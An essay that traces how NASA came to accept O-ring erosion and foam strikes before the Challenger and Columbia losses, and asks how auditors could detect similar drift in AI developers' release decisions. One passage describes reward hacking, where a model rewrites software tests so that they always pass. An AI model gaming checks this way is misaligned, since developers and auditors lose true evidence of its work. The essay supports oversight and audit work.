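# Normalization of deviance at NASA as a target for auditing AI developers

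## NASA flight reviews, AI release decisions and what an audit examines

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization repeatedly accepts a departure from its own standard until the departure becomes the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 with a type of booster seal that its engineers had found damaged after earlier flights. Investigators saw the same pattern behind the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Drift is the short name for the process while it is under way and no accident has exposed it.

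Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face similar decisions. A test turns up something that nobody designed or predicted, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. Whether an outside auditor could catch drift at such a company depends a good deal on how people make these decisions and what they write down.

### The two accidents

Challenger lifted off from Florida at about 11:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Within the first second, smoke puffed from a joint low on the right-hand booster. A flame appeared there at about 58 seconds, and at about 73 seconds the vehicle began to break up, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, concluded in 1986 that the seal in that joint had failed and that the escaping gas had weakened or pierced the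 external fuel tank.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam broke away from Columbia's external tank 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and struck the front edge of the left wing. The crew flew their 16-day mission with the wing breached. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air came through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure from inside. The shuttle broke apart 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and again all seven crew members died.

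### The booster joint and the tank's foam

A shuttle on the launch pad consisted of the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew), an external tank of liquid fuel and oxygen, and two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol made each booster's motor in four steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. At each "field joint" between segments, a rim on the upper segment (the tang) slid down into a slot on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster to close the gap between tang and clevis. A layer of putty on the inner side kept burning gas away from the rubber.

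The seal depended on pressure from the ignition gas, which pushed the putty forward, compressing the air ahead of it and driving the primary O-ring into the gap. This had to happen quickly because the same pressure was bending the joint open, widening the gap at the primary O-ring by as much as 0.029 inches in roughly the first 600 milliseconds. The secondary O-ring was a backup, but tests from 1977 onward indicated that the bending could leave it without a firm surface to press on. Cold made sealing harder because an O-ring at 30 degrees Fahrenheit springs back into shape only a fifth as readily as one at 75 degrees. The air temperature at Challenger's last launch was 36 degrees.

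The Presidential Commission reviewed the joint's history and found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected any hot gas to touch the O-rings.

Foam insulated the external tank, which held liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at minus 423, to keep ice from forming on its skin and breaking off during launch. Machines sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam. Workers sculpted thicker ramps by hand around the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank, and the piece that struck Columbia came from the left-hand ramp. The original specification read, "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank," with an exception only for normal wear from heating. The designers also assumed that only tiny fragments would ever reach the orbiter, and they required its heat shield to withstand an impact of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly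 the energy of a one-ounce weight that has fallen an inch. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery.

To recognize drift, an auditor needs to compare later decisions with an original baseline, the first written standard for a hazard. For foam, the baseline was written in the specification, where anyone could look it up. The O-ring baseline was harder to identify because it lay partly in what the designers had expected and partly in a general rule about backups.

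### How NASA decided to fly

NASA rated each shuttle component by the consequences of its failure. Criticality 1 meant loss of life or of the vehicle, Criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and everything else was Criticality 3. An R after the number marked a component with a backup, so a Criticality 1R item threatened the crew only if both the component and its backup failed. The program's rules required flight subsystems to be at least fail-safe, meaning that the mission could still end successfully after one failure. The rule exempted the primary structure, the pressure vessels and the heat shield. A part that could not meet the rule went onto the Critical Items List as Criticality 1 and could fly only with a waiver, which was formal permission to proceed without meeting a stated requirement.

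Each entry on the list included a "rationale for retention", the engineers' reasons for flying with the part anyway. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, removed the R from the field joint's rating because it no longer counted the secondary O-ring as a full backup. NASA headquarters approved the waiver in March 1983. The rationale relied on the good record of the Titan III rocket, whose joints had a single O-ring, and on pressure tests and trial firings. Such records are useful to an auditor, who can check the requirement, the departure from it, the argument and the signatures.

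Waivers covered weaknesses that engineers knew about in advance. NASA could classify an unexpected problem during a mission as an In-Flight Anomaly. A specific part of the organization then had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA called this closing the anomaly, which did not necessarily require removing the cause. When a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off in June 1983, the orbiter's managers reported the anomaly closed because workers had repaired the damage to the heat shield. The paperwork for the next flight contained nothing about stopping the foam from coming off.

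The program's definitions left room for this. Staff could treat a problem as "in family" if they had met it before, analyzed it and understood it, and managers could approve even out-of-limits performance as in family once it had a precedent. An "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to recur, a definition that fits recurring damage poorly. Even the Presidential Commission, in its criticism of NASA's safety program, described anomalies as "unexpected events or unexplained departures from past experience". By that definition, damage seems less anomalous each time it recurs. An auditor needs a stricter definition, under which an anomaly is any observation that should not occur according to the design, specification or prediction, so that O-ring erosion remains just as anomalous however often it recurs.

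NASA ran the Flight Readiness Review in stages. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates at Level III, and at Level II each element of the program gave its endorsement to the shuttle program manager in Houston. The Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over. It met the day before launch to close out remaining items and discuss any new or continuing anomalies.

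NASA followed the formal steps of its careful review procedure for Challenger's last flight, but senior managers could judge only what reached them. After a flight in April 1985 had serious O-ring damage, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which means a safety issue is serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Presidential Commission, the managers at Levels I and II knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone and that the readiness record would confirm it. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper from the reviews for Challenger's last flight. An auditor who had requested only the top-level file for that flight would have seen nothing wrong with it.

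### How an AI developer decides to release

AI developers follow fairly similar steps before releasing a model, though practice differs between companies and there is no single countdown. The developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous amount of writing and code, then trains it further by scoring its answers and actions and adjusting it toward whatever scores well. During and after this work, staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and of how it behaves, such as whether it stays within the task. Automated monitors scan training runs and real use and raise an alert when the model's activity matches a pattern that somebody has marked as suspicious. A reviewer then has to work out whether the alert matters.

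Some of what turns up is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software and awards a point whenever the repaired program passes its automated tests. The model can earn that point by fixing the fault or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. A developer that discovers this might repair the scoring and retrain. If it records the behaviour and proceeds anyway, it has made an acceptance decision, much as NASA did when it closed an anomaly and flew again. That decision may be reasonable, and an auditor can learn little about drift from a single case.

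The developer sets its own rules for proceeding in its safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. OpenAI, for example, wrote that a model reaching its "High" threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before release, and that a model reaching "Critical" needs them even during development. Nine companies stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve also provided for updating their policies, so these counts hold only for that date, and an auditor would want every earlier version as well as the current one.

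Before release, internal safety reviewers typically compare the test results with the framework and advise the executives who make the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) behind the thresholds. The developer publishes a system card with the model, reporting on its tests, risks and safeguards. The company being examined therefore writes the document that outsiders can see most readily.

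A threshold is partly like a NASA criticality rating, and releasing a model despite a failed check (any test or review with a stated condition for passing) is partly like a waiver. But NASA could measure erosion in thousandths of an inch. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the understanding of risk was still developing, whereas xAI and Magic put more weight on numerical benchmarks. Flexibility is sensible in a young field, but it also makes it harder to show later that a company has moved its own threshold.

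A larger gap is that most frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities, especially help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control by name among their threat models. A model that tampers with its own tests may well cross no threshold in its developer's framework. If the company has not written down elsewhere what it will tolerate from such a model, the auditor has no original baseline and must first reconstruct one from training specifications, test plans or early internal reports.

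### What an audit examines

A governance audit is an independent examination of how an organization makes and records its risk decisions. The auditor reads the organization's rules, selects several decisions and traces each one through the files to find out what the test showed, what the rule required, who agreed to proceed and on what grounds, and whether anyone revisited the decision later. Interviews help where the files have little detail or look suspiciously neat.

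A model evaluator tests a particular model and reports what it did. The evaluator could truthfully report that one model passed in March and its successor passed in September without ever learning that the company had loosened the passing condition in June. Finding that change is the governance auditor's job. But the auditor can find every decision properly argued and signed and still miss a dangerous behaviour that nobody tested for, which is just as serious a limitation.

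Accident investigators use many of the same methods as governance auditors, usually with far more resources. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had 13 members, a staff of more than 120 and support from about 400 NASA engineers. Over nearly seven months, it examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. The Columbia and Challenger investigators also had a known failure to start from. The Challenger commission ruled out the tank, the main engines, the orbiter and the payload, which left the right booster's joint, and then traced that joint through the records back to the award of the contract in 1973. The Columbia board knew which ramp had shed its foam, so it had NASA search old imagery for losses from the same spot. The search found two that no one had noticed at the time.

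An auditor visiting NASA in 1985 would have had nothing to single out the booster joint. The Critical Items List covered every Criticality 1 component on the shuttle, each of which needed a waiver, and the joint was one entry among them. Asking senior people where to look might have steered the auditor away from it. L. Michael Weeks, who approved the joint's waiver at headquarters, told the Presidential Commission that the booster had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

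Inspectors found one field-joint O-ring anomaly in the first nine flights, but from the tenth flight on, more than half of the missions had them. The commission thought that even a cursory look at the failure rate should have raised the alarm before the accident, but nobody had done the analysis. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, agreed that once someone assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". But he was speaking in 1986, when everyone knew which figures to assemble, which leaves open whether an auditor can see drift before an accident has shown where to look.

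## How NASA reclassified O-ring damage and foam strikes

NASA came to tolerate damaged O-rings over about nine years and loose foam over more than twenty, through a series of decisions that mostly came with written engineering arguments. The two investigations published enough of the paperwork to trace each hazard from the first objection to the last flight and identify the standard people applied at each step.

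### A joint that opened under pressure

The booster joint had problems before any shuttle had flown. In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel motor case by filling it with water and raising the pressure to about one and a half times the pressure in a burning motor. The steel held, but instruments at one joint showed the tang and clevis bending apart, although the design analysis had predicted that they would press together. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, recalled a gap of up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol reported the result to Marshall but did not expect serious problems from it and scheduled no further tests of the gap.

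Engineers at Marshall disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and recommended a new shape for the tang. He then drafted memos in January 1978 and January 1979 that John Miller, the chief of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, signed. These memos are the nearest thing to an original baseline for the joint. Ray and Miller objected that the gap forced the O-ring to work in a way that violated government and industry practice. They also noted that Thiokol's contract required every high-pressure seal on the case to be verifiable, and that tests had shown the secondary O-ring to be unsatisfactory. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to Miller and no sign that Thiokol received the memos. When Ray visited two seal manufacturers in February 1979, staff at one of them told him the gap was larger than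 any they had seen and suggested considering a different type of seal.

In 1980, a NASA committee reviewing the shuttle's fitness to fly brought up the joint again. It asked for full-scale tests, including motor firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit. The shuttle program answered that its existing and planned tests were sufficient, and the committee's propulsion group accepted the motor as certified that September.

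Two months later NASA entered the joint on the Critical Items List as Criticality 1R, the rating for a part with a backup. But NASA wrote in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the time of the accident, later read that wording and said he would have rated the joint Criticality 1. Even an auditor who knew nothing about rubber could have seen from the start that the explanation contradicted the rating.

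### Erosion gets a limit

The first O-ring damage in flight occurred on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981. Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches when no erosion was expected, and this was the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Nobody reported the damage at the Level I readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in the system it used to track other flight anomalies, so NASA flew again with no recorded decision to accept the damage.

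In December 1982, Marshall's managers changed the joint's rating from 1R to 1, which meant they no longer officially counted on the backup. Further tests had persuaded them of what Ray had argued since 1977. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described the change as a demotion from 1 to 1R, but the dated documents in the Presidential Commission's report leave little doubt that 1R came first.

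The stricter rating changed little. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying with one working seal, included a test result suggesting that the secondary O-ring would stay seated after all. When he was later asked what it would have taken to restore the 1R rating, he replied, "I thought it was already 1R." Glynn Lunney, who managed the program in Houston and helped approve the waiver, had assumed that there would be two working seals unless a joint's dimensions were at unfavorable extremes. Neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver included that exception. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

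McIntosh's comparison with the Titan III rocket was weak too. In the Titan, tightly fitted blocks of insulation kept most of the gas away from the rubber, whereas the shuttle's O-rings had to withstand most of the pressure.

L. Michael Weeks signed the waiver at headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who had worked on the waiver review in Houston, told the commission's interviewers that NASA approved it so that this flight could launch. Weeks denied any connection. The waiver also bypassed the formal control board for program requirements, although representatives of the board signed it.

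On the tenth flight, in February 1984, gas damaged the O-rings in one field joint and in one nozzle joint, where the motor case meets the exhaust nozzle. Thiokol attributed the erosion to gas passing through a small hole in the putty and striking the O-ring as a narrow jet. It calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, an O-ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall therefore concluded in its problem report that erosion might happen again and was "not a constraint to future launches". On 30 March 1984 the Level I review accepted the possibility of some erosion on the next flight, which launched a week later.

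With that, the standard had changed from allowing no hot gas on the O-rings to allowing no more erosion than a test sample had survived. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the commission that the margin was a factor of about two and a half, because the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inches and tests had shown that a ring could lose 0.125. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, reminded him that the flight reviews had compared possible erosion of 0.090 inches with a tolerable 0.095, a margin of only five to six percent.

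Some engineers saw the weakness at the time. Keith Coates at Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well a partly eroded ring would seal and called its plan for solving the problem "very weak". George Morefield, the chief engineer at another booster contractor, warned Mulloy that a jet that burned through the primary O-ring would strike the secondary in the same way. Headquarters ordered a formal review of the joints, due at the end of May 1984. Thiokol sent a proposal that month but did not deliver its final answer until August 1985, and NASA flew eight missions in between.

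One of NASA's checks was making O-ring damage more likely. After assembling a joint, technicians forced air into the space between its two O-rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that let in jets of hot gas at ignition. In the nozzle joint, the share of flights with O-ring problems rose from 12 percent to 56 and then to 88 percent as the pressure went up. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that each joint really passed the check.

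### The cold launch and the launch constraint

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53 degrees, the coldest so far. Both boosters came back damaged. In one field joint, hot gas had passed the primary O-ring and heated the secondary, which had never happened before.

Engineers call this blow-by. Gas flows past a ring that has not yet sealed and strips rubber from its edge. In the earlier cases, a jet had generally cut into a ring that had already sealed. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, described blow-by as a race in which the ring erodes while it is still closing the gap. The 0.090-inch limit assumed a ring that seals, so it was a poor guide to what the engineers were now seeing.

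Mulloy asked for a full history of the problem before the next flight. Thiokol's engineers reported that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. They concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". The briefing was 18 pages long at Marshall but only one page long at the Level I review on 21 February. That page did not mention temperature and called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had withdrawn its claim of redundancy for that joint more than two years earlier.

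Thiokol then measured how well a squeezed O-ring keeps contact with metal that is moving away from it. The joint in a real booster finishes opening in well under a second. In the test, the ring kept contact at 100 degrees but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75 degrees. At 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

Thiokol found worse damage on 25 June 1985, when it took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary O-ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Gas had passed it and eroded the secondary O-ring by 0.032 inches. Mulloy responded by imposing the launch constraint that he then waived six times.

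Marshall's written rule from 1980 kept a constraint in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser test to the commission. At each readiness review, he presented the data to show that the latest damage was "within our experience base" and that earlier analysis still held. Under that test, each new case of damage widens the range of damage allowed on the next flight. Nozzle O-rings showed heat damage or erosion on five of the six flights that received waivers, although the commission listed no further damage to a secondary ring.

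Mulloy and his colleagues concluded that the O-ring failed in April because it had been unable to seal from the start, and that putty had hidden the fault during a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch. A check at 200 pounds would expose such a ring, and the field joints were already checked at that pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, was not persuaded. She said that because erosion in the nozzle joint had gone so far past the predicted maximum, the similar prediction for the field joint should also have been suspect. Mulloy had placed no constraint on the field joint. At the Level I review on 2 July, nobody mentioned that the erosion far exceeded the latest predicted maximum of only 0.070 inches.

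On 31 July, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in a memo that if the same failure occurred in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be loss of life. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on every case of erosion to date. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical concern, but recommended continuing to fly as long as each joint passed the 200-pound leak check and met two other conditions. Headquarters kept flying, although the Presidential Commission later judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

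Thiokol set up a task force, which collected 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. The task force struggled to get help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, one of its members, opened a report on 1 October with the word "HELP!" and wrote that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. By December he believed that Thiokol should not ship another motor until it fixed the seals. He told the commission that he had voiced this concern, "unfortunately, not to the right people".

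That same month Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system. Closing a problem normally required a correction and proof that it worked, but the O-ring problems had not been corrected. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, had given 17 reasons for closure, including test results and future test plans. When the commission's chairman asked him why he would close a problem that he was still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-standing problems off the list.

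On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall staff recorded the O-ring problem as closed. Mulloy testified that he had rejected Thiokol's request to close it, and that the mistaken entry kept the open constraint out of the readiness review. The dates only partly support him, because the Level I review took place on 15 January, when the system showed that Marshall had received the request but did not yet show the problem as closed.

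### The night before Challenger's launch

High crosswinds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January. When the Mission Management Team met at 2 p.m., it expected temperatures in the low twenties overnight. The managers discussed what the cold might do to water drains, emergency showers and fire equipment at the pad, but according to the Presidential Commission, nobody mentioned the O-rings.

Half an hour later, in Utah, Ebeling gathered Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers. The expected temperature was far below any for which they had data. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, obtained a forecast of about 26 degrees for the planned launch time and asked for a teleconference. He told Ebeling that the engineers, not program managers, should make the decision.

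The first call began at 5:45 p.m. Thiokol presented its concerns and said it thought NASA should delay. Judson Lovingood, one of the two senior Marshall managers on the line, heard a recommendation to delay and thought that Aldrich, at Level II, should know about it. The other, his superior Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz told Marshall's director about the concerns that evening but decided not to take them to Aldrich.

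The second call started at about 8:45 p.m., after Thiokol had faxed its charts to Florida. Boisjoly went through the history of erosion and blow-by. One of his charts came unchanged from the August briefing at headquarters, where it had been part of the case for continuing to fly. He told the commission he had been comfortable flying as long as they stayed within the range of conditions they had already experienced, and this launch would be outside it.

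Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. That flight had the worst blow-by in a field joint, so even the cautious position that night treated existing damage as acceptable. Thiokol's participants left the call to confer, and its management then reversed the recommendation over its engineers' objections. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, attributes the decision not to delay to Thiokol executives and Marshall project managers together. Both groups had looked only at the temperatures of flights with damage, which hid much of the effect of cold.

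The Presidential Commission later listed the joint's temperature at launch as 31 degrees, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. It found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems, the written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is uncertain, because headquarters had heard most of the O-ring history in August and let the flights continue. But the temperature limit and the engineers' objection were new, and neither was reported above Level III.

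### Foam becomes a maintenance matter

The first shuttle flight, in April 1981, violated the foam requirement. Workers had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's heat-shield tiles afterward, and engineers said that if they had known how much debris the tank would shed, they "would have had a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight". But NASA had always expected tiles to wear out and had budgeted for replacing them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this made it easy to start treating foam damage as ordinary wear.

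Five years later, Aldrich told the commission investigating Challenger that large pieces of foam insulation, some a foot by half a foot, had struck an orbiter's underside. He offered the program's response as an example of how carefully it managed risk.

The left-hand ramp, where Columbia's fatal piece came from, shed foam on at least six earlier flights. NASA noticed four of these losses at the time. It closed the case on the first, in 1983, because the orbiter had been repaired. In January 1990, a patch of missing foam up to 28 inches across extended into the ramp. The tank's engineers suspected that gas trapped in hidden pockets was the cause, and they poked vent holes through the nearby foam. They were at least trying to remove a cause, although experiments for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later suggested that other mechanisms might be involved.

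In June 1992 a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off the ramp, and the orbiter returned with a gouge nine inches long, the largest area of tile damage the program had seen. Two NASA offices closed the anomaly on different grounds. The Integration Office in Houston called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank project at Marshall wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Both conclusions stood for ten years, although only the first acknowledged a danger. NASA did not notice the next two losses from the ramp, in October 1992 and March 1994, so nobody had to choose between the two conclusions.

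Foam and other debris from elsewhere received similar treatment:

- In March 1992 NASA launched a shuttle before closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight, which it had not done before. This shuttle returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on the front edge of its right wing. NASA closed that anomaly as unexplained and "most likely orbital debris", even though its safety office was still worried two days before the following launch.
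- After two flights in 1993, the reasons for closing foam anomalies included the note that the debris was "in-family".
- In November 1997 Columbia came back with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch. NASA rated this "out-of-family" and spent nine flights thinning and venting the foam on the affected part of the tank. It then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level".

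The 1997 case is the most revealing because NASA recognized a problem and worked on it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that this work only reduced foam shedding to the level of earlier flights. NASA had begun measuring success against the usual damage instead of the specification.

### The October 2002 strike

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into a flight of Atlantis, a piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the left ramp. It hit the ring joining one of the boosters to the tank and left a dent about four inches wide and three inches deep in the foam there. The NASA group that studied launch film recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew about.

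The program's requirements board, under shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, decided against classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. Instead, it gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. An In-Flight Anomaly had to be resolved before the next launch, but an action only had a due date. The board set this one for 5 December, although the next shuttle was to fly on 10 November. The date later slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

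Managers still had to explain at the next flight's readiness review, on 31 October, why it was safe to go. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, gave them two slides. He argued that:

- foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue, and 112 flights had passed without that kind of damage, including three with known losses from a ramp;
- the design and the process for applying the foam had not changed, and experienced workers had done the job;
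- the chance of losing foam was no higher and no lower than on previous flights.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the ramp's design had changed. Even if it had not, the claim about probability could just as well have been an argument for stopping, because the next flight would have been as likely to lose foam as the last.

A report from headquarters put the chance of avoiding another foam loss at 99 percent. Its calculation left out three earlier losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam, together with the left. The investigators put the actual rate of loss at about one flight in ten. After some discussion, the participants changed the wording from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk" and signed the certificate. They acknowledged a danger but did not change the tank or update the hazard report they were relying on.

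Columbia's readiness review did not discuss the October strike. The rules required discussion of In-Flight Anomalies but not of actions, so labeling the strike an action had also kept it out of that review. An auditor who followed only the list of open anomalies would have lost track of foam strikes just as the largest recent one occurred.

### A date for the space station

That autumn, the shuttle program was working toward a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan, with the Node 2 launch as its milestone. By late summer 2002, meeting that date meant preparing and flying ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch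 date.

Columbia flew a science mission unrelated to the station. NASA had moved two station flights ahead of it, partly to bring a station crew home without a long delay. The first, in October, lost foam, and NASA accepted that loss at the readiness review for the second. If the second flight had slipped past early December, the crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Managers also planned to modify Columbia for station flights as soon as it landed.

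Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure from the Node 2 launch deadline, but employees described a date that they had to meet "at all costs". The Board sided with the employees and called the date an "artificial requirement". The managers' own charts support this view. By December 2002 the charts showed the most probable launch falling between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but managers kept February as the target. The evidence that the deadline affected the decision about the October foam strike is circumstantial. No document links the missing anomaly label to the schedule, and the Board wrote only that the deadline appeared to have influenced the decision.

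### The images nobody took

NASA's film analysts found the foam strike on Columbia's wing on 17 January 2003, the day after launch. No camera gave a clear view of the impact. One had lost sight of the shuttle, another was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece of foam hit an orbiter so late in the climb, so they wanted a picture of the wing in orbit. Bob Page, the group's chair, asked for help from Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site who knew how to request images from the military. Hale agreed to look into it.

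This was the first of three requests for images by NASA engineers or managers, but shuttle managers declined to seek any. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

The first signs of that outcome came within hours. By late afternoon on 17 January, before anyone had analyzed the impact, staff in the flight's engineering support room had logged "low concern", citing the toughness of the wing's carbon panels and the energy of the impact. They added that the contractors would not work on the matter over the holiday weekend and that there was "no rush".

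Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated that the piece was up to 20 inches long and was moving at about 511 miles per hour. Their estimates were close to those in a later NASA case study (2013), which gives a length of 21 to 27 inches and a speed of more than 400 miles per hour.

Their tool for predicting damage, an equation called Crater, was less reliable. It estimates how deep an object will cut into a tile from the object's size, density and speed and the tile's strength. Engineers had checked it against test projectiles of up to three cubic inches. Within that range it predicted more damage than occurred, so people described it as conservative. The foam in their calculation measured 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest test projectile, and nobody knew whether the equation was still conservative at that size. People had taken false comfort from Thiokol's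 erosion limit in much the same way, trusting a calculation outside the conditions it assumed.

NASA's contractor had initially classified the strike as "out-of-family", which should have led to a formal "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities. Instead, the engineers became a "Debris Assessment Team", which the written procedures did not cover. They knew when managers expected their results but had little other guidance.

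Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, went back to the argument that managers had accepted in October. On 21 January she emailed Dittemore: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review, and neither had questioned the argument there. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, most of her inquiries about foam during the mission concerned the next flight, which would need its own justification for launching.

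NASA had handled a similar event differently in December 1988. After film showed debris striking Atlantis, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the heat shield with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The orbiter had 707 dents and had lost a whole tile, and its commander later said that a thick aluminum plate under the missing tile might have prevented a burn-through. Columbia was not carrying an arm in 2003, so its crew could not have made the same inspection, but in 1988 NASA had treated a debris strike as a reason to inspect the orbiter.

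### What the investigators concluded

The Presidential Commission blamed NASA and Thiokol for failing to respond to what their tests and flights had shown. It wrote that they accepted escalating risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'". It also faulted a system that tracked only damage outside previous experience, because damage that recurred was then no longer tracked.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board likewise criticized NASA for relying on past success instead of testing to find out why the shuttle did not meet its requirements. The Board also identified barriers to communication and an informal chain of command as causes, and gave such organizational causes as much weight as the foam.

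Investigators disagreed about how to describe the decisions. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared them to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a person playing Russian roulette knows the gun may be loaded. NASA's managers judged one launch at a time, often after flights without damage, and each decision looked reasonable to them.

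Thiokol and Marshall engineers wrote increasingly alarmed memos about the O-rings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no comparable trail of rising concern about foam. An auditor who searched the files for warnings could have found the O-ring problem in 1985 and missed the foam problem in 2002, when the main evidence was NASA's changing classification of foam strikes.

Both investigations blamed schedule pressure, and the Columbia investigators explained how it worked. NASA would stop flying, sometimes for months, for a fault it had classified as serious. It did not classify the foam and O-ring problems that way, so the shuttle kept flying while work on them continued. The table lists each change of status with the schedule pressure recorded at the time. That pressure is mostly general in the earliest entries and tied to specific launches in the last ones.

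| Hazard and date | Standard or status | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **O-rings**, 1977–1980 | First standard: no hot gas on the O-rings and a working backup (Criticality 1R) | Mainly cost, which had decided NASA's choice of Thiokol |
| O-rings, 1981–1983 | First erosion goes unreported; joint becomes Criticality 1 and flies under a waiver | Headquarters signs the waiver a week before a launch |
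| O-rings, March 1984 | Erosion acceptable, with a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches | Next launch a week after the review; flights continue while Thiokol's study runs late |
| O-rings, February 1985 | Blow-by acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" | Nine flights in 12 months |
| O-rings, July 1985 | Launch constraint on the nozzle joint, then six waivers | Flights continue during work on a new design |
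| O-rings, January 1986 | Final status: "closed" in the tracking system; Thiokol withdraws its 53-degree limit | Crosswinds have already delayed the launch by a day |
| **Foam**, 1981 | First standard: no debris from the tank's critical zone beyond normal wear | A tight launch schedule is part of NASA's original bargain with the White House |
| Foam, 1983–1992 | In-Flight Anomalies, closed after repairs, after venting or as an "accepted flight risk" | In March 1992 NASA launches with a foam anomaly still open |
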